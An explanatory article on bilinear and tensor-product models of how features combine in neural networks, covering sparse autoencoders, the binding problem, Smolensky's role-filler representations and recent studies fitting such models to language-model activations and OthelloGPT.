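# Bilinear and multiplicative models of how features combine in neural networks

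## Features, roles and fillers: the background

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Many of its methods describe a network's internal state as a weighted sum of concepts. Bilinear and multiplicative models also allow products, in which two concepts together contribute a term that neither contributes alone. Researchers are interested in products because a sum shows which concepts are present but not how they are arranged, and the arrangement often matters in language, arithmetic and chess. Cognitive scientists debated this limitation in the late 1980s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

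### Activations and features

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it holds one vector per token, called the activation, often with several thousand entries. Reading the activation entry by entry works badly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers studying single neurons found them "polysemantic", meaning that one neuron responds to several kinds of feature.

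Many researchers therefore look at directions instead of neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that the text is in French or that it mentions a doctor. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that the activation reaches further along that direction the more strongly the feature is present. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write one version as a formula. If the input involves concepts with vectors c₁ to cₙ, the activation h is their sum:

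```
h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ
```

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) reviews several forms of evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Subtracting the vector for "women" from the vector for "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". A linear probe, a classifier that takes one weighted sum of the activation's entries, can often identify a property such as the language of the output. These results show that the activation contains a sum of feature vectors, but not that it contains nothing else. Researchers also differ in what they mean by the hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

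A network also has to represent far more features than its activation has dimensions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, under which the network represents features as directions that are not at right angles to one another. A dot product with one feature's direction therefore also picks up a little of the others.

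### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions without labels. It is a small separate model that takes an activation x and rebuilds it from a dictionary of directions, its atoms d₁ to d_M, where M is much larger than the number of entries in x. It works in two steps:

```
z = σ(W x + c)
x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M
```

The encoder takes the dot product of each row of the matrix W with x, adds the vector c, and applies the function σ, which sets most of the results to zero. The output is the sparse code z, whose entries are the latents. The decoder multiplies each atom by its latent and adds the products to a bias b, which is the same for every input, to give the rebuilt activation x̂. Training adjusts W, c, b and the atoms so that x̂ stays close to x while only a few latents are nonzero.

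Versions differ mainly in σ. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the K largest entries. JumpReLU, the subject of *Jumping Ahead* (2024), keeps an entry only if it exceeds a threshold. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives all three by treating the encoder as a single step of an iterative algorithm for finding sparse codes, with extra trainable parameters to make up for stopping after one step. Whichever σ is used, each latent starts from one dot product, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed atoms. Any dictionary with such a decoder is an additive dictionary.

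### Same concepts, different sentences

With one vector per concept, the additive formula gives "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" the same activation, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If the vector for "doctor" is (2, 1) and the vector for "nurse" is (1, 3), they add up to (3, 4) regardless of who treated whom. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that the same problem arises with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or with "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

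A role is a place in a structure, here the agent (the one who treats) or the grammatical patient (the one who is treated). A filler is what occupies that place. Binding is the information about which filler occupies which role. Conjunction is weaker, since it means only that two features are active together. "Doctor" and "nurse" are both active in both sentences, so establishing their conjunction does not show who treated whom.

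An obvious way to distinguish the two sentences is to give the dictionary one atom for "doctor as agent" and another for "doctor as patient". Such role–filler atoms and the arguments against them long predate sparse autoencoders.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) argued against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a network of simple units. Their main premise was that thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explained this by proposing that the two thoughts consist of the same parts, arranged differently. A unit labelled "John-agent" has no parts, and all it shares with a unit labelled "John-patient" is a word in the label, so a theory built from such units does not explain why the two abilities go together.

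Their second objection does not depend on any claim about human thought. Suppose someone believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. The active features are John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient, but the same features would be active if the person believed that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would distinguish the two beliefs, but then the number of primitive features would grow towards the number of sentences in the language. McCoy and colleagues doubt for a similar reason that large language models store role–filler pairs as independent concepts, since the model would have to learn a separate concept for every combination of a word and a position.

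The systematicity argument is strong against features without internal structure, but it is weaker than it looks against vectors, because two vectors can share structure even when no single unit has any. Explaining how requires a little algebra.

### Products of vectors

The outer product of two vectors, written with the sign ⊗, is the table of all products of an entry of one with an entry of the other. Its order matters:

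```
(2, 1) ⊗ (1, 3)  =  2  6        (1, 3) ⊗ (2, 1)  =  2  1
                    1  3                            6  3
```

A bilinear map takes two vectors and is linear in each while the other stays fixed, so doubling either one doubles the result. An example is B(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁. For x = (2, 1) and y = (1, 3) it gives 2·3 − 1·1 = 5, and exchanging the vectors gives −5. Any bilinear map whose output is a single number is a weighted sum of the products xᵢyⱼ, and the weights form a matrix. The matrix for B has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0).

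Putting the same vector into both slots of a bilinear map gives a quadratic form. For B, this form is zero for every vector, because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number. At (2, 1), for example, it is 2·1 − 1·2 = 0. The form q(x) = x₁x₂ does not vanish, and at (2, 1) it equals 2. But if x₁ measures "doctor" and x₂ measures "nurse", q is large whenever both are present, so it again detects conjunction rather than binding. A product of features captures binding only if those features already carry some information about roles.

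The number of indices needed to pick out one entry is the order of a tensor: one for a vector, two for a matrix. A third-order tensor of size two in every direction has eight entries and can be laid out as two matrices. It describes a bilinear map with two outputs, one matrix for each. If the first output is x₁y₁ and the second is the B above, the matrices are

```
1  0          0  1
0  0         −1  0
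```

and the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3) yield the output (2, 5). Bilinear layers, network layers that multiply two linear maps of their input, have tensors of this kind as their description.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. The table for (2, 1) ⊗ (1, 3) has rank one, whereas the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has rank two because it needs two outer products. The rank of a third-order tensor is defined the same way, using outer products of three vectors. Older texts sometimes use "rank" to mean "order".

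### Smolensky's tensor product representation

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed his answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn over several years. Its standard statement is by Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. He gives every filler a vector f and every role a vector r, represents each role–filler pair by the outer product of the two, and adds up the pairs:

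```
S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ
```

This formula still uses addition, but only to represent the conjunction of the role-filler pairs. The product inside each term binds each filler to its role.

For the running example, keep doctor = (2, 1) and nurse = (1, 3), and let agent = (1, 0) and patient = (1, 1). The verb would need a role vector of its own and would add the same term to both sentences, so the calculation can leave it out. "The doctor treated the nurse" is then

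```
doctor ⊗ agent  +  nurse ⊗ patient  =  S₁

     2  0               1  1            3  1
     1  0               3  3            4  3
```

and "the nurse treated the doctor" is

```
nurse ⊗ agent  +  doctor ⊗ patient  =  S₂

     1  0               2  2            3  2
     3  0               1  1            4  1
```

The concepts are the same, but the matrices differ, though only in the second column. Both role vectors have 1 as their first entry, so the first column of each matrix is doctor plus nurse, (3, 4), the earlier sum that ignores order.

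Unbinding recovers the filler of a role. For the agent it requires a vector u whose dot product with the agent vector is 1 and whose dot product with the patient vector is 0. The vector (1, −1) qualifies, since (1, 0)·(1, −1) = 1 and (1, 1)·(1, −1) = 0. Multiplying each matrix by it gives

```
S₁ u  =  (3·1 − 1·1,  4·1 − 3·1)  =  (2, 1)  =  doctor
S₂ u  =  (3·1 − 2·1,  4·1 − 1·1)  =  (1, 3)  =  nurse
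```

For the patient the unbinding vector is (0, 1), which picks out the second column: nurse in S₁, doctor in S₂.

Smolensky proved that exact unbinding is possible whenever each role has a single filler and the vectors of the occupied roles are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two dimensions are therefore enough for two roles but not for three, which is the other reason for leaving out the verb. If the patient vector were (2, 0), twice the agent vector, the two would not be linearly independent. The two sentences would still have different matrices, with first columns (4, 7) and (5, 5) and zeros elsewhere. But no vector has a dot product of 1 with (1, 0) and of 0 with (2, 0), so the agent would have no unbinding vector. A difference between two sentences' representations is therefore weaker evidence than a successful unbinding.

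The choice of unbinding vector also matters. One shortcut, which Smolensky calls self-addressing unbinding, is to multiply by the role vector itself. This returns the right filler, up to a scaling factor, when all role vectors are at right angles. Otherwise the other fillers are mixed in. Relative to the right filler, each has a weight equal to the dot product of its role vector with the wanted role vector, divided by the latter's squared length. In the example that weight is 1, so multiplying either matrix by the agent vector (1, 0) returns (3, 4), an equal mix of doctor and nurse that doesn't show which is the agent. The error can be small when there are many dimensions and the roles are nearly perpendicular, and McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can be highly accurate in practice even where linear independence fails.

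All of this assumes that the role vectors are known, but the matrix does not determine them. S₁ also equals (3, 4) ⊗ (1, 0) + (1, 3) ⊗ (0, 1), which would put a blend of doctor and nurse in one role and the nurse in the other. An analyst needs other sentences or outside knowledge of the roles to choose between the two readings.

Activations in real networks are vectors, and they need not keep fillers and roles on separate axes. Zhang and McCoy, and McCoy and colleagues, therefore flatten the matrix S into a vector, vec(S), and hypothesize that a real activation h has the form h = W vec(S) + b, where W is a linear map and b is a bias. Training such a model on activations tests whether they fit this form.

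The construction is a good reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematicity. "Doctor as agent" and "doctor as patient" are products that share a factor, and the unbinding vector for the agent works for every filler, including one that has never occurred in that role. A system that can form one of the two sentences therefore has all the vectors it needs to form the other. These properties of the code don't show whether a given network uses such a code.

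Adding role-filler matrices does not keep two events apart. The sum for "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the lawyer called the cook" is the same as the sum for "the doctor treated the cook" and "the lawyer called the nurse", because both have doctor plus lawyer as agent and nurse plus cook as patient. Smolensky describes roles that are themselves products, such as the agent of a particular verb. Each term then has three factors (verb, role and filler), and the terms add up to a third-order tensor that keeps the treating separate from the calling. This requires one vector per verb, per role and per filler, rather than the new primitive for every sentence that Fodor and Pylyshyn feared. If both verbs are "treated", however, the two events are again confused, because the agent of treating has two fillers and unbinding gives their sum.

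Another solution is to define roles by context. In Smolensky's example, the pair "ab" has the filler a in the role "followed by b", which stays distinct when "cd" is added. Likewise, the doctor could fill the role "treater of the nurse". Such roles can fail when letters repeat. If each letter's role consists of its immediate neighbours, a string of three a's contains the same role–filler pairs as a string of four.

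## What an additive dictionary loses, and where a product could restore it

An additive dictionary can fail in two ways on "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor", and a method that fixes one failure may not help with the other. The first step in a multiplicative analysis is therefore to decide which failure to fix.

If a dictionary has separate atoms for fillers and roles (doctor, nurse, treated, agent and patient), "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" both activate all five, so the code does not show who treated whom. If the dictionary instead has role–filler atoms, the first sentence activates "doctor as agent" and "nurse as patient", the second activates "nurse as agent" and "doctor as patient", and an analyst can read the pairing directly. But this dictionary does not link "doctor as agent" to "doctor as patient", an objection Fodor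 and Pylyshyn raised to such units.

### Telling the two cases apart

The direct test is to run both sentences through the encoder and compare the latents. Different codes suggest role–filler atoms, though the analyst still has to check that the same latents separate other minimal pairs. Identical codes mean that either the dictionary dropped the pairing or the activation at that token never contained it. Decoding the agent from the activation with a linear probe rules out the second explanation. Zhang and McCoy trained probes on Qwen3-8B's activation at the full stop of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", and the probes identified the subject and the object correctly more than 99% of the time. If a dictionary for those activations gave both members of a minimal pair the same code, the dictionary would have lost the pairing.

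A low reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary has kept the pairing. The matrices for the two doctor–nurse sentences in the background section have entries 3, 1, 4, 3 and 3, 2, 4, 1. A dictionary that gives both sentences the same code also gives them the same reconstruction, and the best shared reconstruction is their average, 3, 1.5, 4, 2. The squared error is then 1.25 for each sentence, against squared lengths of 35 and 30, so the dictionary accounts for about 96% of each representation even though it has lost the pairing completely.

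Scores for individual latents can also mislead. Zhang and McCoy trained ordinary TopK autoencoders on their sentences and matched each latent with the role–word pair it fitted best, such as "actor as subject". Their quality score is the probability that the latent is more active on a sentence containing that pair than on one without it. The averages ranged from 73% to 98% across six models, but high scores do not establish that the latents are role–filler atoms, because a latent can score highly without distinguishing roles at all. Suppose a latent responds equally to "actor" in either role. With 77 possible objects, only one in 77 of the sentences with another subject has "actor" as the object. The latent is as active on those sentences as on ones with "actor" as subject, but less active on all the others, so it scores about 99.4%. Only a comparison within minimal pairs can rule out this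 possibility.

### The cost of role–filler atoms

Zhang and McCoy's sentences contain five verbs and 77 nouns, each of which can be subject or object. The second kind of dictionary, with one atom per role–filler pair, therefore requires 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 atoms, the number in the supervised autoencoder that they trained with those pairs as labels. Representing fillers and roles separately requires only 82 + 3 = 85 vectors. For 10,000 nouns in ten roles, the first approach would require 100,000 atoms and the separate representation 10,010 vectors.

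Using products reduces the number of things to name, but the resulting model doesn't necessarily have fewer parameters. For language models, Zhang and McCoy used filler vectors with 256 entries and role vectors with four, so the linear map from their products to the activation has 1,024 columns, compared with 159 for the 159-atom dictionary.

A second, more serious loss is that the dictionary can't apply what it learns about a filler in one role to the same filler in another, because nothing links the atoms for the two pairs. In one experiment, Zhang and McCoy removed seven nouns, including "professor", from subject position throughout the training data, and seven others from object position. A dictionary with one atom per pair then has no examples from which to learn "professor as subject". A model that multiplies fillers by roles can learn "professor" from its appearances as object, learn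 "subject" from other nouns, and combine the two. On the 5,145 sentences with a removed pair, the multiplicative model captured on average 95% of the variation in three embedding models' activations, compared with 97% on sentences like those in the training data.

### Four places for a product

The methods in the following sections differ in what they multiply:

```
in the parameters of a probe              d = W vec(f ⊗ r)
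between latents in a decoder              x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ
between coordinates of one activation     z = Σ qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ
between activations at two tokens         s = Σ mᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ
```

In the first formula, the product of a filler vector f and a role vector r determines one direction d. Directions with the same filler, such as "doctor", share a factor that links them, and a list of role–filler atoms lacks this link. The input side does not change. Once training has fixed f, r and W, each d is a fixed vector and the activation is a weighted sum of such vectors, which is why Zhang and McCoy could convert a tensor product model into a sparse autoencoder. For the same reason, good reconstruction by role–filler atoms is not evidence for or against the product model, and evidence for a shared factor has to come from role–filler pairs left out of training.

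The second formula gives each pair of latents its own direction dᵢⱼ, which enters the reconstruction only when both latents are active. PolySAE, a sparse autoencoder with a polynomial decoder, works this way. Because such a term represents a conjunction, it can restore a meaning that belongs to a combination but to neither of its parts, such as the food meaning of "hot dog".

A product between coordinates, as in quadratic latents and bilinear layers, operates on the activation x itself, with a weight qᵢⱼ for each pair of entries. This gives it an advantage over a product between latents, because x may contain a pairing that the sparse code has dropped. If x has one direction for "doctor as agent" and another for "nurse as patient", a quadratic form can detect the whole event by responding to the two together. If x carries no information about roles, the quadratic form detects only that doctor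 and nurse are both present.

The last formula takes an activation x from one token and an activation y from another. Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer, computes scores of this form. Like the bilinear map B in the background section, such a score can change when the two vectors are swapped. It can therefore depend on which token has which feature, and can relate "doctor" at one position to "treated" at another. A dictionary fitted to one activation at a time has no term for that relation.

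### Why products of active latents do not fix the pairing

With a dictionary of separate atoms, it is tempting to add products such as doctor × agent and expect the pairing to reappear. If the latents are simply on or off, it can't:

```
                               doctor  nurse  agent  patient  doctor·agent  doctor·patient
the doctor treated the nurse      1      1      1       1          1              1
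the nurse treated the doctor      1      1      1       1          1              1
```

Products of three or four latents don't distinguish the two sentences either, because every product of ones is one. No decoder, multiplicative or not, can reconstruct the sentences differently, because they have the same code. If training with a product decoder produces different codes for the two sentences, the encoder has learned new latents that represent the pairing.

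Real latents are usually graded, which creates a first exception. Suppose the doctor and nurse latents are 1.0 for an agent and 0.6 for a patient, while the agent and patient latents stay at 1. Then doctor × agent is 1.0 in the first sentence and 0.6 in the second, but the doctor latent alone shows the same difference. Doctor × patient is also 1.0 in the first sentence, even though the doctor is not the patient there, and doctor × nurse is 0.6 in both. The products therefore add nothing to the individual strengths, which already distinguish the sentences. Strength can also vary for reasons unrelated to roles, such as word position, so an analyst who finds a product that separates a minimal pair should check whether one of its factors already does.

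Role–filler atoms are the other exception. The product of "doctor as agent" and "nurse as patient" is 1 for the first sentence and 0 for the second. Here too, the single latents already distinguish the sentences without multiplication, but the product adds a term for the event as a whole. When the input describes two events, multiplying these atoms does not show which agent goes with which patient, because swapping the patients, as in the background section's example, leaves the same atoms active.

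The argument concerns latents for a single activation that describes the whole sentence. At the token "doctor", the only active latents may be doctor and agent. Their product then indicates that the doctor is the agent, because the activation contains no other filler for that role. Whether a product of latents carries information about binding therefore depends on how many fillers and roles the activation represents at once.

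### Composed atoms

So far we have assumed that the dictionary describes the network correctly. But a dictionary may handle combinations badly because training found the wrong atoms, in which case a product may not help.

A dictionary may contain an atom for "red triangle" even though the network represents red and triangle separately. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem, called feature composition, with two related ones. In feature splitting, a broad latent breaks up into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. In feature absorption, a specific latent switches off a general one that should also be active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) partially explains absorption. According to its theorems, a sparse autoencoder can fully recover features that are very rare and do not overlap. In its example, the specialised features "blue circle", "blue square"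 and "blue triangle" come closer to that condition than the general feature "blue" does.

Dictionary size also matters. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, imagine a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is convenient until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree". They prove that if activations are sparse sums of fixed atoms, larger dictionaries recover more of the most common atoms, provided that the sparsity is right and that, in any pair of features, each sometimes occurs without the other. In their tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 atoms had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 atoms. On this theory, if an atom combines features only because the dictionary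 is too small, a large enough dictionary should represent those features separately.

Splitting the atom "red triangle" into "red" and "triangle" removes a redundancy when a picture contains one object. If the picture contains two objects, the split loses the pairing of colour and shape, because a red triangle beside a blue square has the same parts as a blue triangle beside a red square. A score that penalised every composed atom would count both cases against the dictionary. An atom that persists across dictionary sizes is not necessarily simple either, because an atom such as "doctor as agent" could persist just as well if the network stores that pair as a unit.

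### Poorly learned atoms

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied the failure of sparse autoencoders on new combinations of concepts. Its synthetic activations were additive by construction, so missing products could not explain the failure. They followed y = Az, where z lists the strengths of the concepts and A is a random matrix with fewer rows than columns. The training data paired the first concept only with concepts from one half of the list, and the test data paired it with concepts from the other half. The task was to determine whether the first concept's strength exceeded 0.5.

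To find out whether the dictionary or the encoder was at fault, they replaced the encoder with FISTA, an iterative algorithm. FISTA searches for the best sparse code for each activation individually, so it does not depend on an encoder's training data. With the true dictionary, FISTA supported about 97% accuracy on new combinations for problems of 50 to 10,000 concepts. With the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder had learned, FISTA did hardly better than the autoencoder's own encoder. They also measured how well the learned latents recovered the true concepts, by matching latents to concepts and averaging the correlations, so that 1 is perfect. The autoencoders scored roughly 0.15 to 0.4, whether the codes came from FISTA or from their own encoders. A classical method that alternates between FISTA and updates to the dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 at moderate problem sizes.

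The learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions. At 100 concepts, the classical method's atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true ones, where 1 means the same direction. At 5,000 concepts, both methods reached only about 0.2 to 0.35. TopK autoencoders were an exception at 100 concepts, with a cosine of 0.93, but at 5,000 they too selected almost entirely wrong atoms. Most dictionaries for language models are larger than that, so this result is a strong reason not to infer a missing product from poor performance on new combinations.

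Barin-Pacela and colleagues' test has less bearing on binding, because a combination in their data is a set of active concepts with no roles. Even the true dictionary would give the two doctor–nurse sentences the same code if its concepts were doctor, nurse, agent and patient. They also withheld co-occurrences of concepts that were each present in training, and a perfect additive dictionary passes that test. Zhang and McCoy withheld "professor as subject" itself, so an additive dictionary of pairs would have no trained atom for it, however well it had learned the rest. Failure on Zhang and McCoy's kind of test is therefore the better reason to try a product.

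The results on real activations don't settle whether those activations are additive. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, classifiers reached an average accuracy of 95.8% using the classical method's codes, 95.6% using the raw activations and 94.6% using a TopK autoencoder's codes. On the smaller Pythia-70M, the classical method led both alternatives by less than 0.2 points. None of these tasks withheld known combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues found no public benchmark for natural text that does. As a control, an analyst can still generate additive data of about the same size and sparsity as the real problem, train the same autoencoder on them, and measure how badly it does on new combinations. Only a larger failure on the real data would need another explanation.

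### Latents that disappear when a word is added

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) present evidence from natural language that the code for a combination is not the union of the codes for its parts. They first checked that an autoencoder can behave additively. On synthetic activations made from 70 known features, sufficiently wide autoencoders activated nearly the same latents for two features together as for the two separately.

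They then built 200 chains of phrases by adding up to five adjectives to a noun, as in "shovel" and "yellow shovel", and placed each phrase in the frame "This is a …". If the dictionary worked as a list of properties, the latents active at "shovel" should remain active in "yellow shovel". Typically, between 20% and 60% of them dropped out, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. The pattern was similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. TopK autoencoders cannot pass this test because they keep a fixed number of latents active, so any new latent must displace an old one. Only the losses in other types of autoencoder are therefore informative.

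To find the cause, Bolik and colleagues applied the same encoder to earlier layers. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier. At the noun, around 80% of these had values near zero before the activation function, so they had faded without being strongly suppressed. Overlap between non-orthogonal directions seemed unlikely to account for losses of this size. Absorption did not seem sufficient either, because Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to reduce it, showed much the same trends.

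A product is one of several possible explanations. The experiment does not test binding, because "yellow shovel" contains only one object and the color cannot be paired with the wrong one. The network may also compute something different at the noun when an adjective comes before it. Replacing the adjective with a word that adds almost no property, as in "this is a certain shovel", would show how much of the loss comes from adding any word at all. If the encoder is unchanged, a product term in the decoder cannot bring back latents that have dropped out, because it only multiplies active ones.

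## Fitting a role–filler model when the roles are known

When researchers already know the roles and fillers in their inputs, they can supply the pairs and learn the vectors through training. R. Thomas McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Paul Smolensky introduced this approach in 2019 for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector at each step. McCoy and colleagues extended it in 2026 to other architectures and to large language models. The fitted model has gone by several names, and Zhang and McCoy call it a tensor product encoder.

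### The procedure

As in the background section, a tensor product encoder computes ĥ = W vec(S) + b, where S is the sum of the outer products for the input's role–filler pairs. Training keeps the network frozen and adjusts the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b to bring ĥ close to the network's activation h.

The analyst must first choose a role scheme, the rule that assigns each filler its role. McCoy and colleagues illustrate the choice with GRUs (a type of recurrent network) that they trained to reverse lists of up to six letters. A letter's role could be its position from the left, its position from the right, both positions together (the bidirectional scheme), or the pair of letters next to it. As a null hypothesis, they gave every letter the same role, in which case the encoder would represent which letters were present but not their order.

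Zhang and McCoy compared the schemes by feeding ĥ in place of h to the decoder, which writes the output, and counting how often the whole output was correct. They call this measure substitution accuracy. The bidirectional scheme reached at least 99.98% in all ten copies of the network, and positions from the right did nearly as well. Positions from the left and the null scheme did badly. Across all the letter tasks and architectures, neighbour roles did worse than bidirectional roles, even though there were 729 neighbour roles and only 21 bidirectional ones, so a good fit does not come simply from having more parameters.

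The best-fitting role scheme may still be more complex than the one the network uses. For example, bidirectional roles include positions from the left, so they can also fit a network that uses only those positions. To identify the network's scheme, an analyst has to keep simplifying the roles until the accuracy drops.

Substitution accuracy can also exceed the accuracy on the real activations. McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS-20B's activation at the full stop. At the middle layer, the decoder got 71% of sentences exactly right from the real activations and 96% from the encoder's approximations. They conclude that the language model realises a tensor product structure imperfectly and that the encoder supplies a clean version. The encoder has an advantage because the analyst gives it the correct words and roles, and least-squares fitting averages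 out everything else that varies. R², the share of the activations' variance that the approximation captures, is therefore worth reporting alongside substitution accuracy.

The next choice is the number of dimensions for the filler and role vectors. Zhang and McCoy always use more role dimensions than roles, so that every role can have an unbinding vector that recovers its filler. This choice also affects what a good fit can show.

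Finally, the analyst can edit an activation by subtracting the vector for one pair and adding the vector for another. McCoy and colleagues moved "polite" from the object to the subject of a sentence by subtracting "polite" bound to the object-adjective role and adding "polite" bound to the subject-adjective role. They tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS-20B in arithmetic, logic, code and language tasks, and on average the model gave the right answer for the edited input 90% of the time. These edits changed the activations at every token that carried the pair under the role scheme. When they edited only the token in question, replacing a filler worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often.

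### Six language and embedding models

Zhang and McCoy began with small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. Averaged over three architectures and two tasks, their encoders had an R² of 0.94 and a substitution accuracy of 99.97%. For the simplest network on the reversal task, R² was only 0.83, but the decoder still produced every test sequence correctly.

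They then fitted the role–filler model to representations of their 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", each with three role–filler pairs. They used the sentence embedding from three embedding models and the final-layer activation at the full stop from three language models. R² on unseen sentences was between 0.90 and 0.94 for the embedding models and between 0.64 and 0.74 for the language models.

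Zhang and McCoy suggest that language models fit less well because nobody trained their full-stop activations to represent sentences. The fixed template narrows down the cause, because the three words determine the whole sentence and a frozen model should give the same sentence the same activation each time. The encoder's error must therefore come from imperfect fitting or from interactions between the words, such as when the subject's contribution depends on the verb.

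Imperfect fitting accounts for at least some of it. In a later experiment with the same dimensions and training settings but fewer sentences, the encoder for EmbeddingGemma reached 0.99 on ordinary test sentences, compared with 0.92 in the main run. Differences of a few points between models are therefore not worth interpreting.

### Probe and autoencoder weights from one fit

A fitted encoder maps pairs to activations. Zhang and McCoy reverse it to obtain linear probes without training any. First they estimate the sum of outer products from the activation:

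```
vec(S) ≈ W⁺(h − b)        W⁺ = (WᵀW + λI)⁻¹Wᵀ
```

The number λ stops small errors in h from becoming large errors in S. It matters because S often has more entries than h. In the digit experiments, S has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries and h usually has 256, so many different S would give the same h. They choose λ by comparing the estimates with the correct S on a batch of inputs. Multiplying the estimate by the unbinding vector u of a role gives an estimated filler, and the dot product of that with each filler vector f gives one score per word:

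```
score(f, r) = fᵀ S u = d · h + c
```

Every step is linear apart from constant offsets, so the steps combine into one direction d and one constant c for each pair. On Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the constructed probes identified the subject 99.7% of the time and the object 98.3%, compared with 99.9% for trained probes on both. The gap was larger on ModernBERT, where the constructed probes identified the subject 90% of the time and the trained probes 99%. In the digit networks, the constructed probes tended to be weak where the trained probes were also weak. For the first digit in the reversing GRU, the constructed probes reached 57% and the trained probes 59%.

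The same formula gives the weights for sparse autoencoders. Each of the 159 role–word pairs has a latent equal to the pair's score, with negative values set to zero. The decoder is the pseudo-inverse of the encoder matrix. Zhang and McCoy compared these autoencoders with the TopK and supervised ones from the previous section. The table gives R², followed by the quality score described in that section.

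| Model | Tensor product encoder, R² | TopK autoencoder | Supervised autoencoder | Constructed autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.940 | 0.980; 72.5% | 0.968; 99.99% | 0.929; 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.916 | 0.989; 92.6% | 0.987; 97.3% | 0.968; 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.900 | 0.979; 80.8% | 0.965; 99.4% | 0.916; 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.705 | 0.971; 94.1% | 0.998; 99.8% | 0.993; 94.9% |
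| OLMo-2-13B | 0.644 | 0.984; 94.0% | 0.989; 99.9% | 0.982; 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.742 | 0.990; 97.9% | 0.991; 99.5% | 0.985; 99.9% |

In every model except ModernBERT, the constructed autoencoder reconstructs activations better than the encoder it came from. On Qwen3-8B, the autoencoder's R² is 0.993 and the encoder's is 0.705. The autoencoder can do better because it starts from the activation itself and extracts 159 graded scores, whereas the encoder predicts the activation from a list of words, each either present or absent. The autoencoder's high R² shows that most of the variation lies in a space of at most 159 dimensions, but not that the words in their roles predict that variation.

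The construction does not guarantee a sparse code either. When "doctor" is the subject, the latent for "nurse as subject" receives roughly the dot product of the two filler vectors, which can be positive.

Zhang and McCoy also used the encoders for activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and observes how the output changes. Their prompts ended in a passive sentence for the model to complete, as in "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". In the other prompt the subject was "actor". Instead of taking the copied activation from a second run, they computed it by adjusting the activation they already had by the difference between the two subjects:

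```
W vec((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject)
```

They did this for every layer and 14 token positions in three language models. The effects correlated with those of ordinary patching at above 0.999, with an average absolute difference of at most 0.0014, so the computed differences are good substitutes for the real ones. But the experiment changes only the subject, so it does not test whether "linguist" as subject has anything in common with "linguist" as object.

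### Squares and colours in OthelloGPT

Othello is a board game with 64 squares. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that researchers trained on 20 million game transcripts to predict legal next moves, without showing it a board. Researchers had already found that linear probes on its activations can classify each square as empty, holding a piece of the player to move, or holding an opponent's piece. There is one probe direction for each of the three states of each square, or 192 in total.

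Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, treat the squares as roles and the three states, which they call colours, as fillers. Their probe works in the opposite direction from a tensor product encoder. A linear map M turns the activation h into a matrix B, and a vector for the square s and one for the colour c then give a score:

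```
B = M(h)        score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c
```

Training adjusts M and the vectors so that the correct colour gets the highest score on each square. With 52 dimensions for squares and two for colours, the probe reached 99% accuracy on layer 7 activations, the same as separate linear probes. It has 64·52 + 3·2 + 52·2·512 = 56,582 parameters, compared with 192·512 = 98,304 for the linear probes.

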